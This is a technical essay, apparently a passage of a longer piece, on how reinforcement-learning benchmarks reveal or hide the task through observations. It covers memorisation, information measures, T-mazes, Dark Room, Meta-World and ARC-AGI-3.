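Bossfight levels are nearly as recognisable as Bigfish levels, but the agent loses 8% of its score on new Bossfight levels and 60% on new Bigfish levels. Recognising a level only matters if the agent can use that information. Garcin and colleagues suggest that in Bigfish an agent can use the background to recall when and where fish will appear. This doesn't work on new levels, because backgrounds and fish are unrelated across levels.

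They also give a theoretical reason for the link, a bound that they take from Bertrán and colleagues (2020):

gap ≤ √(2D² · I(L;π) / |L|).

Here |L| is the number of training levels, and D is at least twice the largest expected return. According to this bound, agents generalise better if they train on more levels or their actions reveal less about the level.

However, the bound fails if I(L;π) is defined as Garcin and colleagues define it, as the mutual information between the current level's identity and the policy's output. Suppose an agent has memorised the rewarded buttons of the 200 levels and gets one press per episode, worth 1 point if correct. It earns 1 point on training levels and an average of 0.25 on new ones, a gap of 0.75. D is 2. The policy has only four outputs, one per button, so I(L;π) is at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The bound on the gap is then √(2 · 4 · 1.39 / 200) ≈ 0.24,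 less than a third of the actual gap.

The likely explanation is a change of definition. Bertrán and colleagues built on a supervised-learning result by Xu and Raginsky (2017), which uses the information a trained model holds about its entire training sample. The memorising agent holds at least 200 × 1.39 ≈ 277 nats about which buttons its levels happened to have. This value gives a bound of 3.3 points, which is true but useless because the gap can't exceed 1. The measured correlation is unaffected, but the bound can't explain it.

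### When a visible task becomes partly hidden

The hard-to-read map in the first table resembles an example in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021). A robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a new zoo. It receives a picture of a hand-drawn map that always identifies the otter enclosure, but it can also search by walking around and looking through the windows, which succeeds in 95% of zoos.

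The map fully determines θ, so over all possible zoos I(θ;o0) equals H(θ), and the gain from interaction is zero for an agent that can read any map. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map correctly, so standard RL will teach it to go straight to the enclosure. But it has seen only a few maps, and if it reads only 80% of new ones correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows, even though in each individual zoo this is worse than going straight to the right enclosure.

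Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent doesn't see the full state. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training levels. Many complete environments M fit this data, for instance many ways of reading maps that agree on all the training zoos. Each has a posterior probability P(M|D). An episode of the epistemic POMDP works as follows:

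1. The process draws an environment M from P(M|D) and doesn't reveal it to the agent.
2. The agent acts in M and sees M's states as usual.
3. M stays the same until the episode ends.

"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" proves that a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP, where the environment M is hidden and drawn from the posterior P(M|D) given the training data D. This holds if the prior behind P(M|D) is correct. The policy that generalises best therefore treats M as a hidden variable. In general it has to use its history, because what happens in an episode is evidence about M.

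One version of the gain from interaction therefore depends on the training levels, with both returns averaged over P(M|D). For the zookeeper who reads 80% of new maps correctly, this gain is at least 0.15 successes per episode. If the zookeeper has seen enough training zoos to read 99% of maps correctly, going straight to the enclosure beats using the windows, and interaction adds little. The designer can therefore change the gain by releasing more training zoos, without changing the zoos themselves. Using a robot with a pre-trained network that already reads maps could change it too.

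Ghosh and colleagues also built a guessing game from clothing photographs. In each episode, the agent sees one photograph and guesses its label until it guesses correctly, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with DQN, another standard RL algorithm, always gives the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess about a new photograph is wrong, it repeats that guess for the rest of the episode.

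The best strategy is to try the labels in order of probability. With four labels and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this loses 0.6 points on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with each label's chance proportional to the square root of its probability, and it loses about 2.2 points. In 30% of cases, the DQN agent never finishes the episode.

Ghosh and colleagues use the game to show that good generalisation requires memory, but generalising well in this game doesn't require an adaptive policy in the sense used here. The agent can decide the whole order of its guesses as soon as it sees the photograph, because a correct guess ends the episode, as in the room with four corners. The zookeeper is a better example of an agent that needs an adaptive policy, because it has to see the otters before it knows which door to open.

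With only 50 training levels in Procgen's Maze, an ordinary PPO agent got worse on new mazes as training went on and ended up worse than its random starting policy. Ghosh and colleagues' method avoided this decline. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises them for disagreeing, so that the combined policy stays more random where they differ. With 200 levels, it also beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in Bigfish. These policies have no memory either, so the results support the claim that uncertainty about new levels matters, but not the claim that any agent worked out its task during an episode.

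### Memorisation and mutually exclusive tasks

Supervised meta-learning has the same problem in a simpler form, because the system gets its labelled examples for free. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ; E | x, w) = 0,

where x is the new input, ŷ the system's prediction for it, E the labelled examples and w the trained weights. Once you know the input and the weights, the examples tell you nothing more about the prediction. The nearest thing in RL is a first-frame policy.

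Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single function from input to answer can solve them all. "Cats are 0 and dogs are 1" and "cats are 1 and dogs are 0" are mutually exclusive, so a system needs the examples to determine which labelling applies. The rotated-object tasks described earlier are not mutually exclusive, because one network can memorise the standard pose of every training object.

Yin and colleagues also created a leak on purpose. The system had to predict points on a sine wave whose height changed from task to task, and the input included a code for the height. At test time, they replaced the code with a random one. Two well-known methods learned the problem easily without the code but ignored the examples when it was included, and one of them had a mean squared error of 0.91. A penalty on the information stored in the part of the network that doesn't process the examples reduced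 that error to 0.11.

In the pose experiments, systems that memorised had a lower training error than systems that used the examples, so choosing the system with the lowest training error would have meant choosing the wrong one.

### Raising the uncertainty that the input leaves

Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, changed the tasks instead of the network. Ordinary data augmentation alters the input, for example by rotating a photograph, and keeps the label. Meta-augmentation keeps the input and alters the labels with a random key ε, which is the same for the examples and the new input of one task. If each altered label could have come from only one combination of key and original label, then

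H(Y′|X) = H(Y|X) + H(ε),

where X is the input, Y the original label and Y′ the altered one. The input now leaves H(ε) more uncertainty than before, and only the examples can remove it.

For the rotated objects, they shifted all the angles in a task by one of four amounts. If the four are equally likely, this adds 2 bits. The mean squared error on new objects fell from 3.74 to 2.34 for MAML, one of the methods Yin and colleagues had tested.

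Shuffling class labels has a similar effect. Five labels have 120 possible orders, or 6.9 bits, but the uncertainty about one label can't exceed log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. Rajendran and colleagues tested this on photographs, with five classes per task and one example of each. When every class kept the same label throughout training, MAML's accuracy on new classes was 30.2%, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the labels within the same groups of classes raised it to 42.7%, and also forming new groups raised it to 46.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the input insufficient to determine the label, and less from the greater variety of tasks.

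*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) argues that adding noise to the labels of both the examples and the new inputs is not effective augmentation, because the resulting tasks contain no additional information. That seems fair as a point about variety, but shifting an angle still forces the system to use its examples, which is what matters for memorisation.

Models don't always memorise training tasks that they can identify from the input. Rajendran and colleagues trained MAML on handwritten characters with five classes per task, and it reached 98.1% on new characters even when the labels never changed, which made memorising possible. Yin and colleagues had found only 7.8% on the same collection of characters, also with fixed labels. But Yin's test had 20 classes per task and combined the characters differently, and Rajendran's team stopped training early,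 so several things could explain the difference.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The counterpart of shuffling labels is to redraw θ, here the correct button, while keeping the scene. A designer with 200 layouts can pair each one with all four buttons, which makes 800 levels. The first frame still identifies the layout, but on the training levels it now leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the button, where before it left none. Memorising layouts no longer helps the agent choose a button, so it has to press buttons to find the right one, even in layouts it has already seen.

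Changing the colours or the camera angle may make the levels harder to recognise, but it isn't a substitute. Each layout still has only one rewarded button, and an agent with a larger network or longer training may be able to recognise the layout again.

Redrawing θ isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medicines, where each patient is a task. The designer can't shuffle which medicine goes with which symptoms, because the connection is real. Similarly, if the goal in a maze is in view, the designer can't move it without changing the picture.

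The other option is to generate more levels. Garcin and colleagues tried this in a grid world where moss tiles are common near the goal and lava tiles far from it. Agents trained on 512 levels solved 99% of those but only 77% of new ones. When the researchers added levels from a generative model trained on the original 512, agents solved 95% of new levels. Four methods whose generators didn't learn the pattern of moss and lava solved only 29% to 57%. Extra levels make memorising harder, but they help only if cues mean the same thing in them as in the levels the agent will face.

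Redrawing the button leaves 2 bits for the agent to find. Unlike a system that receives labelled examples, an RL agent has to find them by acting. If the episode allows only one press, the gain from interaction is still zero.

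## Can later observations reveal the task without any deliberate inference?

Redrawing the button in every layout removes information about the task from the first frame, but later frames may still reveal it. Suppose a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall of a room. The first frame is the same in every episode, so a classifier trained on first frames can't identify the wind's direction. After a few steps, the agent has drifted towards the eastern wall. A single image of it there is good evidence of the wind's direction, so the agent doesn't have to run a test or remember anything to get that information.

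### Information at each moment of an episode

Three quantities measure how much has been revealed about the task: I(θ;o0) for the first observation, I(θ;ot) for the observation at step t alone, and I(θ;history) for everything up to step t. The history includes both observations, so I(θ;history) is at least as large as either of the other two. It can't fall as the episode goes on, though I(θ;ot) can rise or fall. A designer can estimate I(θ;ot) as before, by training a classifier on frames from step t. The result depends on the policy that collected the frames, since an agent that stands still may never see anything informative.

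| Situation | I(θ;o0), bits | I(θ;ot), bits | I(θ;history), bits | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, perfect lamp that stays lit | 2 | 2 | 2 | Recognise the task |
| T-maze with the sign at the start, halfway down the corridor | 1 | 0 | 1 | Recognise it and remember |
| T-maze with the sign one step away, after a visit to the sign | 0 | 0 | 1 | Go and look, then remember |
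| The same maze, without a visit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Go back |
| Object pulled towards one of four hidden corners, after ten steps | 0 | about 1.5 | almost 2 | React to how it is moving |

(The T-maze and the hidden corners come up below. The 1.5 bits are a rough calculation from the published settings.)

The current observation can also contain more information than the designer put there, because the agent's own behaviour leaves traces in it. Suppose each observation in the button game with a useless lamp shows the last button pressed and whether it gave a reward. An agent could start with the leftmost button, stay on a button that gives a reward, and otherwise move one to the right. This rule earns 18.5 points on average, as much as the best adaptive policy. It needs no memory, because the last button pressed shows which earlier ones failed. If the agent has just pressed the third button and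 got nothing, the first two must have failed as well.

Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, list a benchmark task with the same loophole. In Repeat First, the agent has to spend up to 831 steps naming the first value it saw. They estimate that an optimal policy needs to look back only two steps, presumably because the agent can copy its own last answer.

### The T-maze

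Bram Bakker proposed the T-maze as an RL problem in 2001. A corridor leads to a junction, and the goal lies either up or down from there. A sign on one corridor square shows which way, and all the other corridor squares look alike.

In the passive version by Ni and colleagues, the agent starts on the square with the sign. The first frame reveals the one bit that identifies the task, and the corridor reveals nothing more. An agent that remembers the sign earns 1.0, while an agent that sees only its current square has to guess at the junction and earns 0.5 on average. The difficulty is remembering the sign until the junction. The gain from interaction is still zero, because an agent could choose its whole route as soon as it sees the sign.

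Remembering the sign can be very hard. Ni and colleagues compared the LSTM, an older network that updates a compact memory at each step, with the Transformer, which can look back over the whole episode. Transformer agents solved mazes that required them to remember the sign for 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250 and did worse than guessing. Judging task inference by the score would make the Transformer agents seem better at it, although there was nothing to infer.

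In the active version, the sign is one step to the left of the start, so the first frame reveals nothing, a first-frame policy can only guess, and the gain from interaction is 0.5. With this small change, both kinds of agent failed at a corridor length of 250. Ni and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a reward. The step to the left affects the reward only at the far end of the corridor. Memory can't be the obstacle, because the Transformer agents had managed much longer corridors, and their returns showed that they could reach the junction. So an agent can fail a test that requires interaction for reasons unrelated to inference, here because it never learned that stepping left to look at the sign was useful.

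Researchers can also measure what information the agent's internal state contains. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, trained recurrent networks on a passive T-maze with a corridor of 50 squares. They estimated the mutual information between each network's internal state and the correct belief about the state of the maze. Return rose with this information (the correlation was 0.82), and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return. But the belief covers both the agent's position and the goal's location, and at most 1 bit can concern the goal. A network that tracked its position perfectly but lost the goal's location could still have more than 5 bits. Measuring only the information about the goal, at the junction, would show whether the network had retained the goal's location.

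### When the current state reveals the task

The wind example in the opening comes from Smirnov and colleagues, who study world models, networks that predict what the environment will do next. Researchers often randomise the physics between episodes and test whether a world model improves when they add a component that infers the hidden physics parameter. This component can help only if the current state lacks some of the information needed to predict the next one.

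Predictive headroom measures what is left out. Let s be the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The headroom is

I(θ; s′ | s, a),

the amount by which revealing θ would lower the log loss of the best possible prediction of s′ from s and a. It can be small for two reasons. An agent moving along the downwind wall doesn't drift, since the wall stops it, so the wind makes little difference to the next step. In the open, the wind does make a difference, but the agent's position already hints at it.

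To tell the two apart, Smirnov and colleagues compute two reference values. Both measure how much predictions differ between tasks when each task keeps its original probability, as if the state revealed nothing about θ. The fixed reference averages over states and actions chosen in advance, and the matched reference averages over those the agent visited. A drop from fixed to matched shows that the agent spends its time where θ matters less. The headroom also averages over the visited states and actions, but weights each task by how often it led to that state and action. A further drop from matched to headroom shows that the tasks are no longer equally plausible once the state is known.

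They tested three environments, with 5,000 episodes of random actions at each setting:

- Wind is a small grid world. Each episode has its own probability of a one-square push along each axis, and its own directions.
- Resistance uses the same grid, but every action fails with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9.
- Attractor is a point mass on a plane, pulled towards one of four hidden corners. The agent sees its position and velocity.

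| Environment | Fixed reference, nats | Matched reference, nats | Predictive headroom, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Wind and Resistance end up with similar headroom for different reasons. In Wind, the places the agent visits account for a drop of 29%, and the new task weights remove 88% of the rest. In Resistance, the hidden failure rate hardly changes single-step predictions anywhere. An agent could still estimate that rate quite well by counting failures over a whole episode, so the history can carry information about θ even when headroom is low.

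Attractor is the clearest case of later observations revealing the task without deliberate inference. The mass starts at rest near the centre, wherever the corner is, so I(θ;o0) is zero. The pull then accelerates the mass toward the corner. After ten steps, the signs of the two velocity components should identify the corner in more than 90% of episodes, even under random actions. An agent that observes its velocity can respond to the hidden corner without memory or exploration.

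The remaining 0.109 nats are not negligible, though. Over a 50-step episode, a predictor with perfect memory can learn at most ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats about the corner, so giving it the corner as an input could improve its predictions by at most 1.386/50 ≈ 0.028 nats per step on average. If the estimate of 0.109 nats is right, memory alone could supply at least 0.08 nats of it. The estimate is probably too high, because the best prediction without θ has to be fitted from data and an imperfect fit inflates the headroom.

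Smirnov and colleagues then erased the evidence by resetting parts of the state during the episode while keeping θ fixed.

| Reset | Headroom in Wind, nats | Headroom in Attractor, nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Whole state, every 10 steps | 0.411 | 0.473 |
| Whole state, every 2 steps | 0.723 | not reported |
| Position only, every 10 steps | not reported | 0.143 |

Resetting the position alone barely helps in Attractor, because the velocity still points to the corner. A designer who moves the agent to a random place could therefore wrongly assume that the task is hidden again. However, the resets don't isolate the effect of erasing evidence. In Wind, they also raise the headroom by moving the agent away from the walls, where the wind had little effect.

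Wind episodes end when the agent reaches the goal, so winds that blow towards the goal probably produce shorter episodes and less data. A skewed mix of tasks can lower the headroom even if the state reveals nothing about the task. Attractor avoids this problem because all its episodes have the same length.

Smirnov and colleagues state several limits of their study. All three environments are synthetic, and the transition probabilities are known exactly, which is rarely true of a physical robot. The actions were random. A trained agent would visit other states, so its headroom would have to be estimated from its own data. Its actions might also reveal what it had inferred, which random actions can't. The measure covers only the next step, while a planner may need predictions about states that hardly occur in the data. They also trained no policies and ignored rewards, so the study doesn't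 show how many points an agent could gain by knowing the wind.

Smirnov and colleagues propose that designers publish the headroom next to the list of randomised parameters. If the matched reference is already low, the designer should change the parameters or the places the agent visits. If only the headroom is low, the designer should check the mix of tasks and then look for the part of the state that reveals θ.

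### What a gap between agents with and without memory shows

A more common test compares returns. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call an environment memory improvable if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. The lower reference point is the return of an agent without memory that sees only the ordinary observations, and the upper one is the return of an agent that sees more of the state or a record of everything it has observed. If an agent with memory scores above the lower reference point, memory is a likely explanation. Their benchmark collection, POBAX, contains environments chosen to have a gap between these two returns.

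They show most results as learning curves, but two environments have rules simple enough to calculate the gap. In their T-maze, the reward is 4 for the correct arm and −0.1 for the wrong one. With a corridor of n squares and a discount factor γ, the best return is 4γ^(n+1). An agent that walks straight to the junction and guesses has an expected return of 1.95γ^(n+1), or 49% of the best.

The other is Battleship, played on a 10-by-10 grid with four hidden ships that cover 14 squares. The agent loses 1 point per shot, gains 100 for sinking all the ships, and cannot fire at the same square twice. Firing at random takes about 94 shots on average and scores about 6 points. An agent that could see the ships would need 14 shots and score about 86. No agent that has to search can average 86, so Tao and colleagues use the average score of a strong search strategy as the ceiling instead.

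Battleship and the T-maze are both memory improvable, but only Battleship requires the agent to infer θ. The first observation in Battleship gives no information about where the ships are, and each hit makes the neighbouring squares more likely to contain a ship. In the T-maze, the first frame reveals the task.

In other POBAX environments, agents use memory to recover hidden parts of the state rather than the task. The simulated walking robots in Walker and HalfCheetah receive only velocities, so the agent has to reconstruct its position from earlier observations. The goal and physics are the same in every episode, so H(θ) is zero. A version of the survival game Crafter hides the inventory, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying. These environments are reasonable tests of memory, but a gap there is not evidence of task inference.

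Repeating the first observation to the memoryless agent at every step separates the cases. In the T-maze this closes the gap completely, and POBAX gives its full-state agent this same reminder. In Battleship it changes nothing. Where a gap remains, the agent needs something it saw later, though that may be an inventory or a speed rather than θ.

The size of the gap can also be misleading. On several walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent networks with some features hidden outperformed memoryless networks that saw everything. The recurrent networks were apparently easier to train, an advantage unrelated to missing information. POBAX only partly avoids this problem. In RockSample, a game about a rover that tests rocks for value, and in the two velocity-only tasks, it takes the ceiling from a recurrent network and the floor from a memoryless one, so part of the gap may come from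 the type of network. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) addresses a related problem by building each game in a fully observable and a partially observable version with the same observation and action format. It also argues that returns in the partially observable version alone can't show whether memory caused an improvement.

### Detecting that something is missing

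The ceiling requires access to the hidden state. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, offer a test that needs only the agent's own experience. It compares two ways of estimating an observation's value, meaning the return that follows it on average. The Monte Carlo method averages the returns that actually followed. One-step temporal-difference learning adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which assumes that the past no longer matters once the current observation is known. The λ-discrepancy is the difference between the two estimates. (λ is a setting that runs from 0 for the one-step method to 1 for Monte Carlo.)

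Suppose the correct arm of a T-maze gives a reward of 1 and the wrong arm gives 0, with no discounting. The agent always walks to the junction, then goes up two times in three. If the sign says "up", the Monte Carlo value of the first frame is 2/3. The one-step method gives 1/2 because it passes the value back through corridor squares that look the same under both signs. The discrepancy of 1/6 shows that the corridor observations leave out information relevant to the reward. If the agent went up half the time, both estimates would be 1/2 and the discrepancy would be zero.

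Allen and colleagues prove that such coincidences are rare. If any policy in an environment has a non-zero discrepancy, almost all do. In a fully observable environment, the discrepancy is always zero. They also describe an exception, Parity Check, in which the agent sees two colours in turn and must choose a direction according to whether they match. Every observation has an expected return of zero, so the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Giving the agent almost any random one-bit memory breaks this symmetry and makes the discrepancy non-zero.

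The discrepancy can also serve as a training signal. In a large version of RockSample, ordinary agents learned to leave immediately for 10 points and never improved, while agents trained to reduce the discrepancy went on to score higher. But a forgotten sign and a hidden velocity both produce a discrepancy, and as Allen and colleagues note, the measure shows that an agent needs memory but doesn't identify what it should remember.

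### Counting the steps until the task is known

None of these tests measures when the agent could know the task. Arumugam and Singh (2022) define such a measure, the information horizon, in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive MDP, includes the agent's belief about which environment it is in as part of the state. They assume a finite list of possible environments, all known in advance. A policy's information horizon is the first step at which the entropy of the belief is zero, whatever has happened so far. The problem's information horizon is the largest value over all policies.

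A value of 1 means that the agent knows the environment before it acts. If an episode has H steps, a value of H means that the agent may need all of them to identify the environment, and an infinite value means that some policy may never identify it. Arumugam and Singh use this value to speed up planning, since a planner can stop tracking beliefs once the task is certain.

Taking the worst policy makes the measure awkward for judging a benchmark. In the active T-maze, an agent that walks straight to the junction never sees the sign, so the horizon is infinite, even though one step to the left would have revealed it. The button game's horizon is also infinite, because an agent can press the same wrong button 20 times. Noise is a further problem, since in Attractor the belief may come very close to certainty without ever reaching it. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that the worst case can be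 too strict and suggest considering fewer policies. They also mention the option of accepting a small remaining entropy.

The smallest value over all policies seems more useful to a designer. If the agent may use the first observation before the count starts, that value is 1 for the passive T-maze and 2 for the active one. It is 4 for the buttons with a useless lamp, since three misses identify the fourth button. The agent then has 17 presses left to use what it has learned.

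## Do benchmarks that promise hidden tasks hide them?

Dark Room is a benchmark simple enough to check by hand. An agent stands in a grid of identical cells, one of which is the goal. It sees only its own coordinates and earns 1 point for every step it spends on the goal. Researchers use Dark Room to test in-context RL, in which a trained network improves at a new task by using its own history as input, without any change to its weights. The goal stays in place for many episodes, so o0 here is the first observation of the first episode.

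### What Dark Room withholds

In a 10-by-10 room where the goal θ is equally likely to be any cell, H(θ) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. The first observation, o0, is the starting cell. If the environment picks that cell independently of the goal, o0 has the same distribution under every θ, so H(θ|o0) is still 6.64 bits and I(θ;o0) = 0. This includes the case where the agent always starts in the same cell. A rule against starting on the goal would reveal only log₂(100/99) ≈ 0.0145 bits, because the agent could rule out its starting cell.

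Hiding the goal also makes interaction valuable here. An agent that ignores its rewards takes a route unrelated to the goal, so at each step it has a 1 in 100 chance of being on the goal square. Over 100 steps it earns exactly 1 point on average, whether it sweeps the room, wanders about or stands still. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) used this version of the room, and the random play in its data earned 1.1 points. An agent that starts in a corner, sweeps the room and stays where it first receives a reward earns about 50 points.

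*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022) used a smaller room, with 81 cells, a fixed start in the centre and only 20 steps per episode. Any policy that ignores rewards averages 20/81 ≈ 0.25 points per episode. The best possible search averages about 2.6 in the first episode, and an agent that knows the goal averages about 16.5, so most of the gain from interaction comes in later episodes. The paper's harder variant has 289 cells and gives a reward only once per episode. Within one episode, a fixed sweep is as good as any other search, so the whole gain from interaction comes from going straight back to the goal in the next episode.

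Algorithm Distillation trains a Transformer to imitate the learning histories of an ordinary RL algorithm. To show that the Transformer itself learns by trial and error, Laskin and colleagues wanted environments that no agent could solve at first sight. They required many tasks, episodes short enough for several to fit in the Transformer's input, and tasks that are hard to infer, meaning that the agent can infer the task only from rewards or that the task is partially observable. They rejected Atari games and the OpenAI Gym tasks partly because the observations or the frequent rewards often reveal the task.

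The "or else" makes the condition too weak, because it allows partially observable environments whose first frame reveals the task, such as a T-maze with the sign at the start. Most of the benchmark's environments still meet the stricter half of the condition.

One comparison by Laskin and colleagues indirectly tests whether the first observation reveals the task, though they trained no classifier on first observations. They trained a second Transformer only on the behavior of experts that had already learned each task. An expert walks straight to its goal, so the imitator could have done the same if the starting cell had revealed the goal. In Dark Room, the imitator's returns stayed flat or fell. It improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, because a random start sometimes put it next to the key.

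| Environment | First observation | What the agent must find | H(θ), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room, 9 by 9 | The centre cell, always | The goal cell | 6.34 |
| Dark Room, 10 by 10 | The starting cell | The goal cell | 6.64 |
| Dark Key-to-Door, 9 by 9 | A random starting cell | The key's cell and the door's cell | 12.68 |
| Miniworld | An image of a room with four coloured boxes | The colour of the target box | 2 |

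Miniworld, the second environment of Lee and colleagues, is the only one in the table for which we can't work out on paper whether the first observation reveals the task. The image shows the boxes but not which one gives the reward, so it reveals nothing about the task as long as the arrangement of the boxes doesn't depend on the target. Checking this requires the code or a classifier.

The first observation can also reveal the task completely in the same room. Lee and colleagues tested their agent online, where it starts with no data and has to explore, and offline, where it first receives a dataset of earlier play in the same room. The dataset arrives before the agent's first action, so it belongs to o0. An expert's play shows exactly where the goal is. Random play shows it only if the player happened to cross the goal, yet the agent still averaged 61.5 points from random data. That is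 a good result for inferring the goal from a record, but only the online test requires the agent to find the goal by acting.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) still uses Dark Room, with a 10-by-10 room and 100 steps. Like Lee and colleagues, it trains on 80 goals and tests on the other 20. An agent that had memorised the 80 training goals would search those cells first and reach the test goals last, so memorising would lower its score here.

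### Meta-World masks the goal's coordinates

In Meta-World, the agent controls a robot arm and usually observes a list of numbers instead of an image. The list gives the position and opening of the gripper, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same values from the previous step, and three coordinates for the goal. The meta-learning variants mask the goal by replacing those three coordinates with zeros. ML1 varies the goal within one family of tasks, such as pushing a puck. In ML10, the agent trains on ten families and is tested on five others.

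In ML10, θ therefore has two parts, the family f and the goal position g, and the information splits accordingly:

I(f,g;o0) = I(f;o0) + I(g;o0|f).

Masking removes the most direct source of the second term but doesn't change the first. A door handle and a drawer handle have different coordinates, so the objects may identify the family, as they do in LIBERO's Object suite. Three of the ten training families (reaching, pushing, and picking up and placing) start with a small object on a table. If those three look alike and the other seven are recognisable, 0.3 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.48 of the 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the family remain after o0.

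In some task families, masking the goal's coordinates with zeros doesn't hide the goal either. A drawer is closed when it reaches a fixed place in its frame, so the drawer's coordinates reveal where it has to go. In the reaching task, the goal is a point in space that isn't tied to any object, so masking does hide it.

On training tasks, the object's starting position can also reveal the masked goal. For tasks such as pick-and-place, Meta-World's public code fixes the two together, and ML1 has 50 training tasks. The starting position can therefore identify the training task, just as a wall layout can identify a level in a game. This helps little on new tasks.

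No one appears to have published a measurement of how well a classifier can predict the task family or the goal from Meta-World's first observation, so all of this is inferred from how the benchmark works. The experiment would take little compute, since the observation has only 39 numbers.

### The first frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, is a set of 135 handmade puzzle games, 25 of them public (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or what completes a level. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and should win.

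The design rules limit what a player can guess. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and their names are meaningless four-character codes. Players may rely on what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, fall and bounce. Each game should also differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The foundation tests this by checking whether a single program that solves two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

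A first frame can still contain a lot of information about the task. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes the public game FT09, in which a click changes a tile's colour and small patterned tiles specify which of their neighbours must match a reference colour. The first frame shows everything that defines the finished pattern except the rule for reading the patterned tiles, and someone who knew that rule could plan every click.

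This makes I(θ;o0) awkward to apply. If θ is the identity of the game, H(θ) is log₂ 135 ≈ 7.1 bits, and the first frame presumably reveals all of it, because the games look different. But knowing that a game is FT09 helps only an agent that has met FT09 before, and for that agent it is enough. The foundation has released a program that identifies the game and then replays recorded human play, with no further inference, and it scores 100% on every public game. For this reason the foundation keeps 110 games private and doesn't report public scores on its official leaderboard.

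A private game should be judged by how much of its rule a newcomer could guess from the first frame. That depends on the newcomer's experience, so usable information is the better measure. A classifier can't estimate it in the usual way, because each rule occurs in only one game. Researchers could instead ask people or models to state the rule after seeing a single frame, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes no such test.

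Its authors describe these checks:

- Random play for up to 1,000,000 steps must not win any level after the first, which serves as a tutorial.
- A program maps the states reachable in a level and estimates how often random play would win. The limit is 1 in 10,000.
- Ten members of the public try each game, and at least two must complete it on first contact.

The limit evidently doesn't bind tutorial levels, since random play wins the first level of one public game, LS20, with probability 1/355.

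Random play is only one blind policy, and it is a poor stand-in for a first-frame policy. A long maze with a visible exit would pass the random test, although anyone who looked at it could plan the whole route. A level that required 50 presses of the same key in a row would also pass, because a player choosing at random among seven actions would have about 1 chance in 10⁴² of making them, but a blind policy that always pressed that key would solve it.

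The human data address the question more directly. For each game, the foundation compares the fewest actions anyone needs once the rules are known with the fewest that a first-time player used on each level. It interprets the difference as the extra actions needed to explore and learn the rules. If the first frame revealed everything, good planners would show almost no difference. The measure is imperfect because a first-time player may be lucky or plan badly.

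### Do simple strategies reach every public game?

Liew (2026), an independent researcher, claims in the preprint *Explore Before You Solve* that "non-intelligent strategies" can reach all 25 public games. If blind policies really won every game, the benchmark would have a serious problem even if its first frames revealed little.

The 25 games fall into four groups:

| What reached the game | Games | Did the agent need to see what its actions did? |
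|---|---|---|
| One particular action, once | 10 | No |
| One particular action, chosen after a trial of its effect | 5 | Yes |
| One action repeated, from about 30 to 200 times | 9 | No |
| Up to 50 varied actions chosen by a language model | 1 | Yes |

So even by Liew's count, blind policies reach only 19 of the 25 games. In the other six, the agent used something it saw after acting, which is what the benchmark is meant to require.

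"Reached" means that a local copy of the game software returned a win signal, and some of those signals are doubtful. Liew reports a software fault that produces false wins in 18 of the 25 games, and one of his two tallies for the full set includes them. He also says he hasn't confirmed what causes the one-action win in FT09, which followed a logged error each time. That win is hard to reconcile with the description by Lehmann and Vahdati, who replayed their own recorded games through the official service to check that the results agreed.

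His random baseline raises another doubt. It took 200 random actions in each game and won none, although ten of the games can supposedly be won with a single press. If that press worked at any point in a game, random play should have won those ten almost every time. The press may work only as the first action, but even then a player choosing at random among seven actions would miss it in all ten games only about 21% of the time.

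One press can't complete a game with at least six levels, either, so a genuine one-press win would probably be a win on the tutorial level. The official scoring gives such wins little credit. If a first-time human needs h actions for a level and the agent uses a, the agent scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

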